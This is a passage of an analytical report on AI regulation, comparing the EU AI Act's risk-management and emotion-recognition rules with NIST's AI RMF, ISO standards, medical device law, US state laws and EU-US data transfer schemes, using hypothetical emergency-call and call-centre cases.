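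These annexes amount to an official crosswalk. In the British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), a table matches clauses of the standard with requirements of the main directive and has a column for qualifying remarks. Below the table, CEN listed seven "content deviations" and explained for each what the standard allowed, what the directive required, and what manufacturers therefore had to do.

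| Subject | ISO 14971:2007 | The directive, as the annex interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may disregard them. | The manufacturer must reduce all risks, whatever their size. |
| Acceptability | The manufacturer seems free to set the threshold. | The manufacturer may not apply a threshold before reducing all risks and weighing them against the benefits. |
| Cost | The manufacturer may reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". | The manufacturer must reduce risks "as far as possible", whatever the cost. |
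| Weighing risks against benefits | Necessary only for risks above the threshold | Always necessary |
| Types of safeguard | The manufacturer may stop when one type makes the risk acceptable. | The manufacturer must use every type that improves safety. |
| Safe design | The standard doesn't define it. | It covers both design and construction. |
| Safety information for users | Counts as reducing risk | Does not reduce the remaining risk any further |

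The entry on acceptability is an objection to letting organisations decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, as the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 do. The entry on cost is the most relevant to the €40 million redesign. The annex says that the directive requires risks to be reduced "without there being room for economic considerations", so manufacturers and the firms that certify their products may not use ALARP to weigh cost.

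The annexes applied only to devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer of infusion pumps could follow the same core text everywhere, but it could not rely on that text alone to meet its duties in Europe.

Certifiers and manufacturers resisted. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group brought together large certification firms such as TÜV SÜD and BSI with industry associations. In its paper, the group complained that a strict reading gave manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk and could put safe, affordable devices out of patients' reach. The group also made a good legal argument. Under the directive's preamble, "reducing" risk was to be interpreted in a way that took account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The annex's complete exclusion of cost is hard to reconcile with that wording.

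Under the group's proposed compromise, a manufacturer could stop reducing risk once a device met recognised standards for its type, or once further measures would no longer improve safety. It would have to record its reasons and could not trade safety against business interests. The paper carries a notice on its first page that the Commission did not accept it.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino, two legal scholars in Australia, quote a consultant whose advice was less open. He or she told manufacturers who wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". One consultant's advice does not show how many companies did this, but it suggests how a ban on considering cost could fail, with companies still weighing money against safety in a file that inspectors don't see.

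The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which replaced the main directive, kept the phrase "as far as possible" but defined it to mean that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as they can "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Fraser and Bello y Villarino give an example from ISO's guidance. An electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with an electric current, would be less dangerous at lower power, but below a certain power it would no longer work, so the manufacturer does not have to reduce the power that far. The definition therefore lets a manufacturer consider the loss of a device's usefulness, but does not mention the manufacturer's costs.

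ISO revised the standard in 2019. According to *Medical Device Risk Management*, a page by the device design company StarFish Medical, a note in the new edition lets a manufacturer's policy follow either ALARP or the EU formula. In its 2019 webinar *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, the British standards body BSI confirmed that EU law requires risk to be reduced as far as possible. BSI reports in a later paper that the EU's Official Journal now lists the European version of this edition, with a 2021 amendment, as a harmonised standard. The same text can serve countries that allow ALARP and countries that do not, because it names both options and leaves the choice to each country's law.

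Cost probably still affects European practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that certifiers accept "state of the art" safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible. They think the phrase in practice means something like current good practice in the industry. That depends partly on what companies can afford, so cost can influence a certifier's decision without being mentioned.

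If the law on medical devices applied to the emergency-call software, the company could not refuse the redesign just because it cost €40 million. It could refuse if the redesign made the software so slow that more callers came to harm overall. It would also have a fairly good defence if none of its competitors had adopted anything similar.

### Why the EU wanted its own AI standards

The Commission could have treated ISO's AI standards in the same way, by adopting them and listing the gaps. Research by its scientific advice body, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives this approach some support. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that the international standards then under consideration already covered part of what the AI Act requires.

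But Commission and JRC officials were more critical of two of those standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI risk management guidance in ISO/IEC 23894, in the European Commission's webinar *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024). They found that both standards focused more on organisations than on products, contained too few firm requirements, and left technical gaps. They also objected to the standards' objectives and terminology, including the definition of risk.

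The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The officials contrasted this with definitions of risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an expected result. According to its crosswalk on NIST's list, ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000, a general risk standard for organisations. NIST also adapted part of its definition from ISO 31000, and says that the consequences of AI can be positive, negative or both.

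In the emergency calls example, a manager using the broader definition could include faster answers, higher sales and ten injuries in one assessment of risk. Under the AI Act, the sales are not part of the risk and could only be considered later, when someone decides whether the risk of injury is acceptable. The contrast is weaker for NIST's AI RMF than for a standard purely about business risk, because the AI RMF lists harm to individuals and communities among the things an organisation should take into account.

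The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief, makes the objection more strongly. It finds that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals, and it calls these "fundamental differences". This is too simple for ISO/IEC 42001, which also includes assessments of a system's impact on individuals and society. But the standard still lets the organisation decide how much of that impact to accept.

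Some of the JRC's other reasons are unrelated to values. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it has no requirements for a company to meet and cannot give a presumption of conformity. That alone ruled it out. If a crosswalk paired it with Article 9, the two would therefore differ in technique and possibly also in values.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that the Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. The committee responsible is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk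 management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

### The replacement standards in late 2026

The new standards took longer than the Commission had hoped. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip its final vote if its public consultation (the enquiry) had a positive result. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. The two bodies also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of "already active experts", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

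The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. The formal vote on it closed in June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN has since published the standard, but it will give a presumption of conformity only if the Commission reviews it against the Act and then cites it in the Official Journal.

The risk management standard is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026. The German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. JTC 21 is also working on standards for trustworthiness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

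The draft on risk answers the JRC's main complaint because it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is not meant for managing the risks that organisations themselves face. However, it is surprisingly close to ISO/IEC 42001 on who sets the limit. It requires developers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The 2012 annex to ISO 14971 objected to a similar freedom in the older standard, although the AI draft also has sections on evidence for the criteria and on fundamental rights. The Commission could still object to the draft.

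In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that a general AI standard could hardly set one level of acceptable risk for every use. They point out that a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in software that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards describe the tests and that separate standards for each sector set the pass marks. A standard for emergency services could then limit how often software may rank a serious call too low. Until such standards exist, the developer makes the first decision about acceptable risk in Europe too.

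This narrows the gap between the AI Act and the American and international frameworks. The company with the emergency-call software would write its own criteria under all of them. But in Europe it would also have to show that it had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible, and an authority could reject its judgement.

### Who should make the judgement?

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but left out the definition of that phrase that the medical device law had added. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the Act was still a proposal, called this unworkable. Every developer has to stop reducing risk somewhere, and if the law does not say where, developers will stop at the "state of the art". That leaves the decision to standards committees and to the large companies whose practice others copy.

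They illustrate the danger with Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it was willing to accept, in order to keep up with OpenAI. If good practice means what the leading companies do, a race between two of them could raise the risk that everyone else has to bear.

Instead they favoured a test of reasonableness, as in negligence law. A developer would consider how likely and severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much it reduces the system's usefulness. They recognised that developers profit from resolving doubts in favour of lower costs, so they proposed weighting the test towards caution, as ALARP does, and involving regulators and the people affected in deciding what counts as acceptable.

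The European Parliament had proposed much of this. Its amendments would have required that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable, that outside experts and stakeholders be involved where relevant, and that precautions be weighed against a system's benefits. The final Article 9 includes none of these three changes, but it does use Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" in place of "as far as possible". The provision limiting the article to risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate came from the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

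In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), University of Oxford scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "acceptably risky". They say people's trust in a public service depends on much more than acceptable risk, so experts could declare a system's risks acceptable without giving citizens enough reason to trust it.

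*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) argues that standards bodies lack the democratic authority to answer hard questions of value, but that if they only write down what everyone already agrees on, those questions pass to developers. The draft risk standard seems to take the second approach, since it lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

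The three authors prefer standards that require tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the authority to decide can do so locally. The company with the emergency-call software would have to publish the 1 in 10,000 figure, and perhaps also the redesign it had rejected. A city's ambulance service could then decide whether to pay for the safer version. The ambulance service would be a more legitimate decision-maker than the seller, but a caller's safety would then depend on the city's budget. A national regulator of the kind that Fraser and Bello y Villarino want to involve could prevent that.

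Critics of the standards process have made similar complaints to EU institutions. A case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, concerned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. A presentation in the Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* papers describes the committee as broad, with businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs from more than 20 countries. But giving the last stage of drafting to small groups of already active experts makes it harder for newcomers to influence the result.

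### Does "acceptable" leave room for cost?

A developer who wanted to avoid the €40 million redesign could argue that the Act is more flexible than the word "feasible" suggests. People normally consider what an alternative would cost before they judge a risk "acceptable". The article also covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate, and calls for an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* takes this approach, linking "acceptable residual risk" to ALARP and to proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should not exceed what its purpose justifies.

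These arguments have some force, but the structure of Article 9 is against them. A developer has to both reduce the risk and make sure that the remaining risk is acceptable, so finding the present design acceptable does not cancel the duty to improve it. EU legislators could also have mentioned cost if they wanted it to count. They did so in the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to take "the cost of implementation" into account when they decide how to secure personal data, but Article 9 has no such words.

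Article 9 covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate, and this limit is the developer's best argument. But the limit makes more sense as an exclusion of problems that a developer can't fix through design or information, such as a shortage of ambulances. If a precaution's cost made a risk unreasonable to mitigate, that risk would fall outside Article 9 altogether, and the developer would not even have to judge whether it was acceptable.

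A court might still read proportionality into the duty, especially for a change like the second redesign, at €44 million per injury. No court has had the chance to do so, because Article 9 does not apply to emergency-call software until December 2027. The outcome will probably resemble the law on medical devices, in which cost is not an official excuse but affects what counts as the state of the art. Even if courts allow cost to count, the company would have to persuade an authority that €40 million was out of proportion to nine injuries, whereas under the AI RMF it could decide that for itself unless another law set a limit.

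## Does one side protect rights where the other weighs costs and benefits?

The dispute over the €40 million redesign was about how much a caller's safety should count against money. Lawmakers can also decide that an interest is too important to weigh against money at all. Many people believe Europe regulates AI this way because it starts from rights, while the United States adds up costs and benefits. If that were true, almost every row of a transatlantic crosswalk would pair two different kinds of rule.

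### Rights, welfare and proportionality

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game, because a person with a right can stop a policy even if it would make most people better off. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned this way in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to save others, even though shooting down a plane might save thousands of people on the ground. Dworkin was less strict than the court, and accepted that a government could override one person's right in order to protect another person's rights or prevent a catastrophe.

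On the opposite view, a government should add up everyone's harms and benefits and choose the policy with the best total. US federal agencies come close to this when they write major safety rules. The Department of Transportation, for instance, counts each death a rule prevents as a benefit of more than $13 million.

Suppose 500 people work at the call centre that wants to detect frustration in its employees' voices. The company expects to gain €600,000 a year from shorter calls and fewer resignations. The software costs €100,000, and each employee would want €400 a year to put up with it, or €200,000 in total. The benefits exceed the costs by €300,000, so on a cost-benefit view the company should buy the software. Someone who thinks employees have a right not to have their feelings monitored would reject it without looking at the total.

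Many courts, including the EU's, use a method between these two, called proportionality. A court asks four questions about any measure that limits a right:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim? Helping frustrated staff is one.
2. Does it actually serve that aim? This is doubtful if the software often mistakes a regional accent for anger.
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive work as well? The call centre could give employees a button to call a supervisor.
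4. Is the gain important enough to justify the harm to the right?

The software could easily fail at the third question, before anyone weighs the €600,000. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a version of this test and also says that a limit on a right must have a basis in law and respect the "essence" of the right. The essence requirement works like a trump, because a measure that destroys the core of a right fails however useful it is.

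The German legal theorist Robert Alexy tried to make the fourth question more precise with a formula:

weight of the right against the aim = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line of the fraction is about the right and the bottom line is about the aim. In the top line, I is how serious the interference with the right is, and in the bottom line it is how important the gain is. Both are graded 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). W is the general importance of the right or aim, and R is how reliable the evidence is, graded 1, ½ or ¼. If a judge thinks that monitoring feelings is a serious and certain intrusion (4 × 1), that the benefit is moderate and merely plausible (2 × ½), and that the two W's are equal, the result is 4. The right prevails whenever the result is above 1. If the software reliably prevented violent attacks, the benefit would be graded 4 × 1, the result would be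 1, and Alexy would leave the choice to the legislature.

The numbers make the method look more precise than it is, because the result depends on how the judge grades the intrusion. In the call-centre case, a judge who grades it as light gets a result of 1. But the formula shows how proportionality differs from adding up costs and benefits. If the company doubled its number of customers, the gain in euros might double, while a judge could still call the aim moderate. Möller, in *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*, describes proportionality as the dominant approach to rights and says it seems to contrast starkly with Dworkin's idea of rights as trumps.

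### The ban on inferring employees' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* apply the ban to specific cases but do not bind the courts.

| Use | Result under the guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through their voices | Banned | Employees are in a weak position against their employer |
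| It tracks customers' anger instead | Not banned, but high-risk | The ban covers only work and education |
| It uses the software only to train staff, and HR never sees the results | Allowed | The results cannot affect anyone's job |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout | Banned | The medical exception does not cover general well-being |
| An employer measures the stress of people who work with dangerous machines | Allowed if strictly necessary | It protects life and health |
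| A system infers mood from the wording of messages | Outside the ban | Wording is not biometric data |

The burnout case comes closest to a trump. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse the voices of 1,000 nurses to offer early help to those close to collapse. The nurses would gain most, and their union might support it, but it would still be illegal. The article has no exception for consent, so the ban is stricter than an ordinary right, which its holder can usually waive. It resembles a minimum wage, which workers cannot agree to give up because an employer could pressure them into it.

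The Act's preamble gives several reasons for the ban. One is that emotion recognition is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Better software would weaken this reason but strengthen another, which is that emotion recognition intrudes on privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. A perfect reading of a nurse's feelings intrudes more than a poor guess. Only the first reason fits easily into a cost-benefit analysis.

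The exceptions do involve weighing costs and benefits. According to the European Commission, an employer that relies on the safety exception must consider whether something less intrusive would work, and must limit how long and on whom it uses the system, which are requirements of proportionality. The training exemption goes further. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act Spotlight on Emotional Recognition Systems in the Workplace* (2025), a legal blog post, points out that this exemption appears nowhere in the Act or its preamble. The Commission seems to have allowed this use because it thought it would do little harm.

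Deciding what the ban covers also takes judgement. For example, software might analyse employees' faces on video calls to predict whether they intend to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the article mentions only emotions, so it may not cover intentions. The Commission interprets it as covering both in its guidelines.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that in 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded customer calls. It applied the EU's general data protection law and called for a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. So the authority had already reached much the same result as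 the ban by weighing interests.

A legislature can also arrive at a flat ban by weighing its effects. It might conclude that a few companies would use the software well, many would misuse it, and inspectors could not tell them apart. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Act's whole risk-based approach as aiming for a proportionate balance between the benefits of AI and values such as safety and fundamental rights. A ban is therefore weak evidence that legislators think rights override costs and benefits. Their stated reasons are better evidence, and here those include dignity as well as bad science.

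### What a crosswalk row would lose

In all six cases in the table, a company following the AI RMF would ask whether the system's benefits justify its risks. NIST does consider the employees' interests. Its definition of privacy in the first crosswalk with Japan refers to "human autonomy, identity, and dignity" and to freedom from intrusion. But a company following the AI RMF treats dignity as one consideration among several, so the hospital could go ahead if it expected the system to prevent more suffering than it caused.

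A row that placed Article 5 beside the AI RMF's decision on deployment would leave out how each responds to new evidence and how EU law distinguishes employees from customers. If a trial showed that the burnout software prevented fifty resignations a year instead of five, the hospital's case under the AI RMF would become much stronger, but its position under Article 5 would not change. A manager following the AI RMF might also think angry customers and angry employees deserve similar protection from the software, and the row would not show that EU law treats them so differently.

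Japan's voluntary Guidelines don't fit a simple division between Europe and everyone else. Under their human-centric principle, businesses must at least not violate human rights. This is a limit on what a business may do, not a factor for it to weigh, although the principle leaves open which uses violate a right. Whether a framework is binding therefore doesn't determine whether it gives rights priority or allows them to be weighed against other considerations.

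### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Apart from its bans, the AI Act addresses rights most directly in Article 27. From December 2027, some organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. They will have to describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do to them, who will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

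The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for most high-risk uses. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A German city that buys the hiring software from Ohio will have to make an assessment, but a German supermarket chain that buys it will not, even though a rejected applicant has the same interest at stake in both cases.

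The assessment also does not work as a veto. *The European Union's AI Settlement* (Gauci, 2025), which builds on work by the legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, compares it with the impact assessment in EU data protection law. Under that law, a company whose plans remain high-risk despite its safeguards must consult the data protection authority before it starts. Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, calls the AI Act's version "far less of a red light". It mainly records how an organisation has dealt with foreseeable harm. Gauci also contrasts the AI Act's assessment with environmental law, under which the builder of a motorway must assess the effects and let the public comment before getting permission.

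This is largely right about the period before a system goes into use, but afterwards the Act lets authorities order a company to withdraw a system that endangers fundamental rights, even if it meets all the technical requirements. An applicant would still depend on the authorities to do so.

Threats to rights are also hard to measure. Grozdanovski and De Cooman note in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the risks in the proposed Act, unlike those in EU environmental and health law, were not measurable threats of physical harm. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) finds that methods for managing risks to rights are immature compared with those for health and safety. The foreword to *Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, singles out decisions about who gets public benefits or asylum. An official can count how many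 claimants a system wrongly rejects, but it is much harder to grade how badly the system damages a claimant's right to a fair procedure when it rejects them correctly without an explanation they can understand.

A crosswalk could reasonably match Article 27 with the AI RMF's advice to document a system's effects on individuals and communities. Under both, an organisation writes down who could be harmed and what it plans to do about it, then usually decides for itself whether to proceed. They differ in who must do this and whom they must notify, but these are differences of technique, and the word "rights" in Article 27's title makes the gap look larger than it is.

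### The Council of Europe's convention

The EU and the United States have both signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban uses they find incompatible with these.

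The treaty is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including three by the organisation's member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only one ratification. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three required from member states.

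The parties have not all accepted the same duties, because each can choose how to deal with private companies. A country can apply the treaty's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. According to declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the principles to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will use the AI Act. If the United States ratified, it might argue that promoting the AI RMF was an appropriate measure. The call centre could then infer its employees' emotions in Ohio but not in Germany, while both governments claimed to follow the same treaty.

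### Counting words in three jurisdictions

Treaties and declarations show that governments use similar words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) tries to measure whether governments use those words in similar ways. It draws on official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. The three texts it names are the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

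For each jurisdiction, they built a network of important terms. A program moved through the texts in windows of 15 words or fused phrases and recorded which terms appeared together. It then scored each pair of terms:

NPMI = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they never appear apart. Guo and Zhang used these scores to find the nearest neighbours of "safety" and of the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

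| | Nearest neighbour | NPMI | Windows with the neighbour | Of these, also with "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

From this, Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. This fits much of what other sources report, such as China's rules on content, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Each mention of a word falls into about 15 overlapping windows, so "robustness" apparently occurs only once in the American texts, close to "safety", which is too little to support a claim about a country's approach to AI. The European result rests on 83 mentions of "health", but "health and safety" is a stock phrase in EU law, so the two words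 would score highly together whatever the drafters thought about AI. The Chinese result rests on about nine mentions of "stability", which scores only slightly higher than "evaluation".

Another of their measures, degree centrality, counts against the idea that Europeans talk about rights and Americans about costs. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms in its network that it is linked to. "Right" scores 0.367 in the American network, where only "risk" scores higher, and 0.306 in the European one.

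This gap is also small. The scores correspond to 18 and 15 links out of a possible 49. The European network also lists "fundamental rights" as a separate term with 15 links. Combining the two terms could easily put the EU ahead.

The choice of American texts probably matters more. Their most frequent term is "automated system", with 209 mentions, against 151 for "AI". The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights uses that term throughout, so the collection probably includes it, although it dates from October 2022. If so, its title alone would add to the count for "right". President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, as Dhiman notes. The American network therefore seems to describe mainly the Biden administration's language. It shows that rights were prominent in recent federal texts, but not that they still are.

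### Is the problem values, or the lack of a shared object?

Guo and Zhang argue that coordination fails because the three jurisdictions regulate different things, not because they disagree about values. They call this "structural incommensurability". If they are right, a crosswalk is more like a table that matches traffic laws with shipping laws than one that hides a moral dispute.

Officials in different countries can sometimes seem to disagree when they are only using the same word differently. A Chinese official who asks whether a chatbot is safe may be thinking of its political statements, while a European inspector who asks about safety may be thinking of a faulty medical device.

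The call centre is a counterexample. An American manager and a European inspector could describe the same software, employees and recordings, and agree on how accurate the software is. They would still disagree about whether it should be legal, because they give the employees' privacy different weight.

The choice of what to regulate can also express a value. China regulates the content that AI generates partly because its government values social stability over open political debate. Guo and Zhang describe the EU's approach in terms of rights and China's in terms of political order, so their account of what each side regulates already includes a difference in values.

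Guo and Zhang's method could not have settled this question. They counted neighbouring words, which shows how officials write, but they did not examine any attempt at coordination to see why it failed. They acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what regulators do. Their conclusion is a useful warning that a crosswalk row may match two different subjects, but it is not a good reason to stop looking for differences in values.

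### The divide within each jurisdiction

A more serious problem with contrasting European rights and American cost-benefit analysis is that the AI Act is largely a product safety law, and American constitutional law contains some of the strongest rights in the world.

Kaminski (2026), explaining the AI Act to American lawyers, describes its core as Europe's product safety regime and calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton" around softer technical standards. Almada and Petit (2025) see the Act as a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and argue that the combination could fail if lawmakers ignore how differently the two work. A lift manufacturer can test a cable until it breaks and then add a safety margin, but no similar test shows how much discrimination a hiring program can safely cause. Yet the Act puts both kinds of harm through the same process, in which a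 developer reduces the risk and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That judgement involves weighing, whether or not cost counts in it.

American courts often treat constitutional rights more like trumps than European courts do. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes this categorical approach as characteristic of American constitutional law and contrasts it with the proportionality analysis that many other modern courts use. The review covers *Rights as Trumps?* by Jamal Greene, an American law professor who wants US courts to adopt proportionality. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, also sees advantages in it, including for disparate impact claims. *Proportionality in the Age of Populism* argues against Greene that proportionality may not suit the United States.

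The usual contrast is reversed for deepfakes. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material. The judge accepted that the state had a strong interest in honest elections, but found that the law restricted more speech than necessary. This test of necessity lets American courts consider context, but they start with a heavy presumption in favour of speech. A European court would be more willing to balance free expression against the protection of voters. The EU's judges have also used proportionality to protect rights, when they criticised American surveillance.

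However, constitutional rights in the United States mostly restrain the government, so they would not help an employee of a private call centre, whatever the software inferred. EU legislators have extended rights to cover many dealings between private parties, as they did with the ban on emotion recognition. The two sides therefore differ partly over who has to respect a right. An American could care as much about privacy as any European and still think the law should restrain the police more tightly than employers.

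Even this narrower contrast has exceptions. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff, including devices that analyse stress in the voice. The law exempts government employers and, in some cases, private ones such as security firms. If the call centre in Ohio used its software to judge from employees' voices whether they were lying about sick leave, it would probably break federal law, however much money it saved. It would not break federal law by using the same software to detect frustration.

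That law is probably a closer American match for Article 5(1)(f) than anything in the AI RMF. Both bar employers in advance from most uses of machines to read employees' inner states. But a compliance officer would not find that law in a crosswalk of AI frameworks, because Congress passed it decades before such frameworks existed.

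## What happened when recognised equivalence was tested?

A manager who overlooked the lie-detector law would probably learn of it when an employee sued. AI crosswalks have hardly been tested in this way. The AI Act's main high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027, so no company can yet have defended itself against a charge under them by citing its work on the AI RMF or its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

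People who build crosswalks still have to rely on imagined cases. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, maps the AI RMF to Canadian federal and provincial rules, and promises documentation that satisfies several jurisdictions at once. The evidence for this is three illustrative scenarios, about visa applications, hospital scans and hiring in Quebec, rather than any regulator's decision. Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has validated the *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* taxonomy in long-term field studies.

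### Colorado's defence

Colorado came closest to giving this kind of match legal force. Its AI Act of May 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by software that helps decide matters such as hiring and lending. According to Dhiman, the Act recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which lets a company avoid liability even if the state proves a violation.

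To use the defence, a company had to follow a framework, discover the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then fix it. Suppose a lender in Denver found that its software unlawfully rejected too many applicants from one ethnic group. The lender could use the defence if it corrected the software, but not if it only measured the gap and recorded its reasons for leaving it, even if it had followed the AI RMF at every step. Colorado's legislators treated work under the AI RMF as evidence of good management, but not as a substitute for the duty itself.

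The Act referred to the latest version of the AI RMF, so NIST could have changed the conditions of the defence by removing the framework's advice on equity, without a vote in Colorado.

No company ever got to use it. The legislature had postponed the Act to 30 June 2026, and enforcement was already on hold when the governor signed a replacement in May, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The new law covers decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

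The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defences, and leaves discrimination to older laws. Without the duty, companies needed the defence much less, so the repeal doesn't show how well the AI RMF matched the duty.

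A Texas law in force since January 2026 contains a similar defence for companies that find their own violations and follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. But the Texas ban on discriminatory AI covers only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Colorado's 2024 Act also covered unintended unlawful effects. The two legislatures disagreed about whether unintended unequal results should matter, but both accepted NIST's guidance as part of a defence. They could do so because careful management is compatible with either view of fairness.

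### Three agreements on personal data

Transfers of personal data from the EU to the United States offer much better evidence. Since 1995, EU law has restricted transfers to countries that do not protect personal data adequately. Once the European Commission adopts an adequacy decision for a country, companies can send data there without further permission, and national regulators can't block the transfers unless the EU's courts strike the decision down.

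The United States has no general privacy law for companies, so the Commission approved a series of schemes that American companies join by certifying that they follow a list of privacy principles.

| Scheme | What the Commission declared equivalent | Result in court | Nature of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour, 2000 | Privacy principles for companies | Struck down in 2015 | Technique on the formal ground, but the judges also objected to values |
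| Privacy Shield, 2016 | Similar principles, plus US limits on surveillance and an ombudsperson for complaints | Struck down in 2020 | Mainly values |
| Data Privacy Framework, 2023 | Similar principles, plus new limits on surveillance and a new review court | Upheld in 2025; appeal pending | None found so far |

### Safe Harbour and the missing half of the comparison

Companies that joined Safe Harbour promised, among other things, to tell people how they used their data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that broke these promises. Safe Harbour had 3,246 member companies by September 2013.

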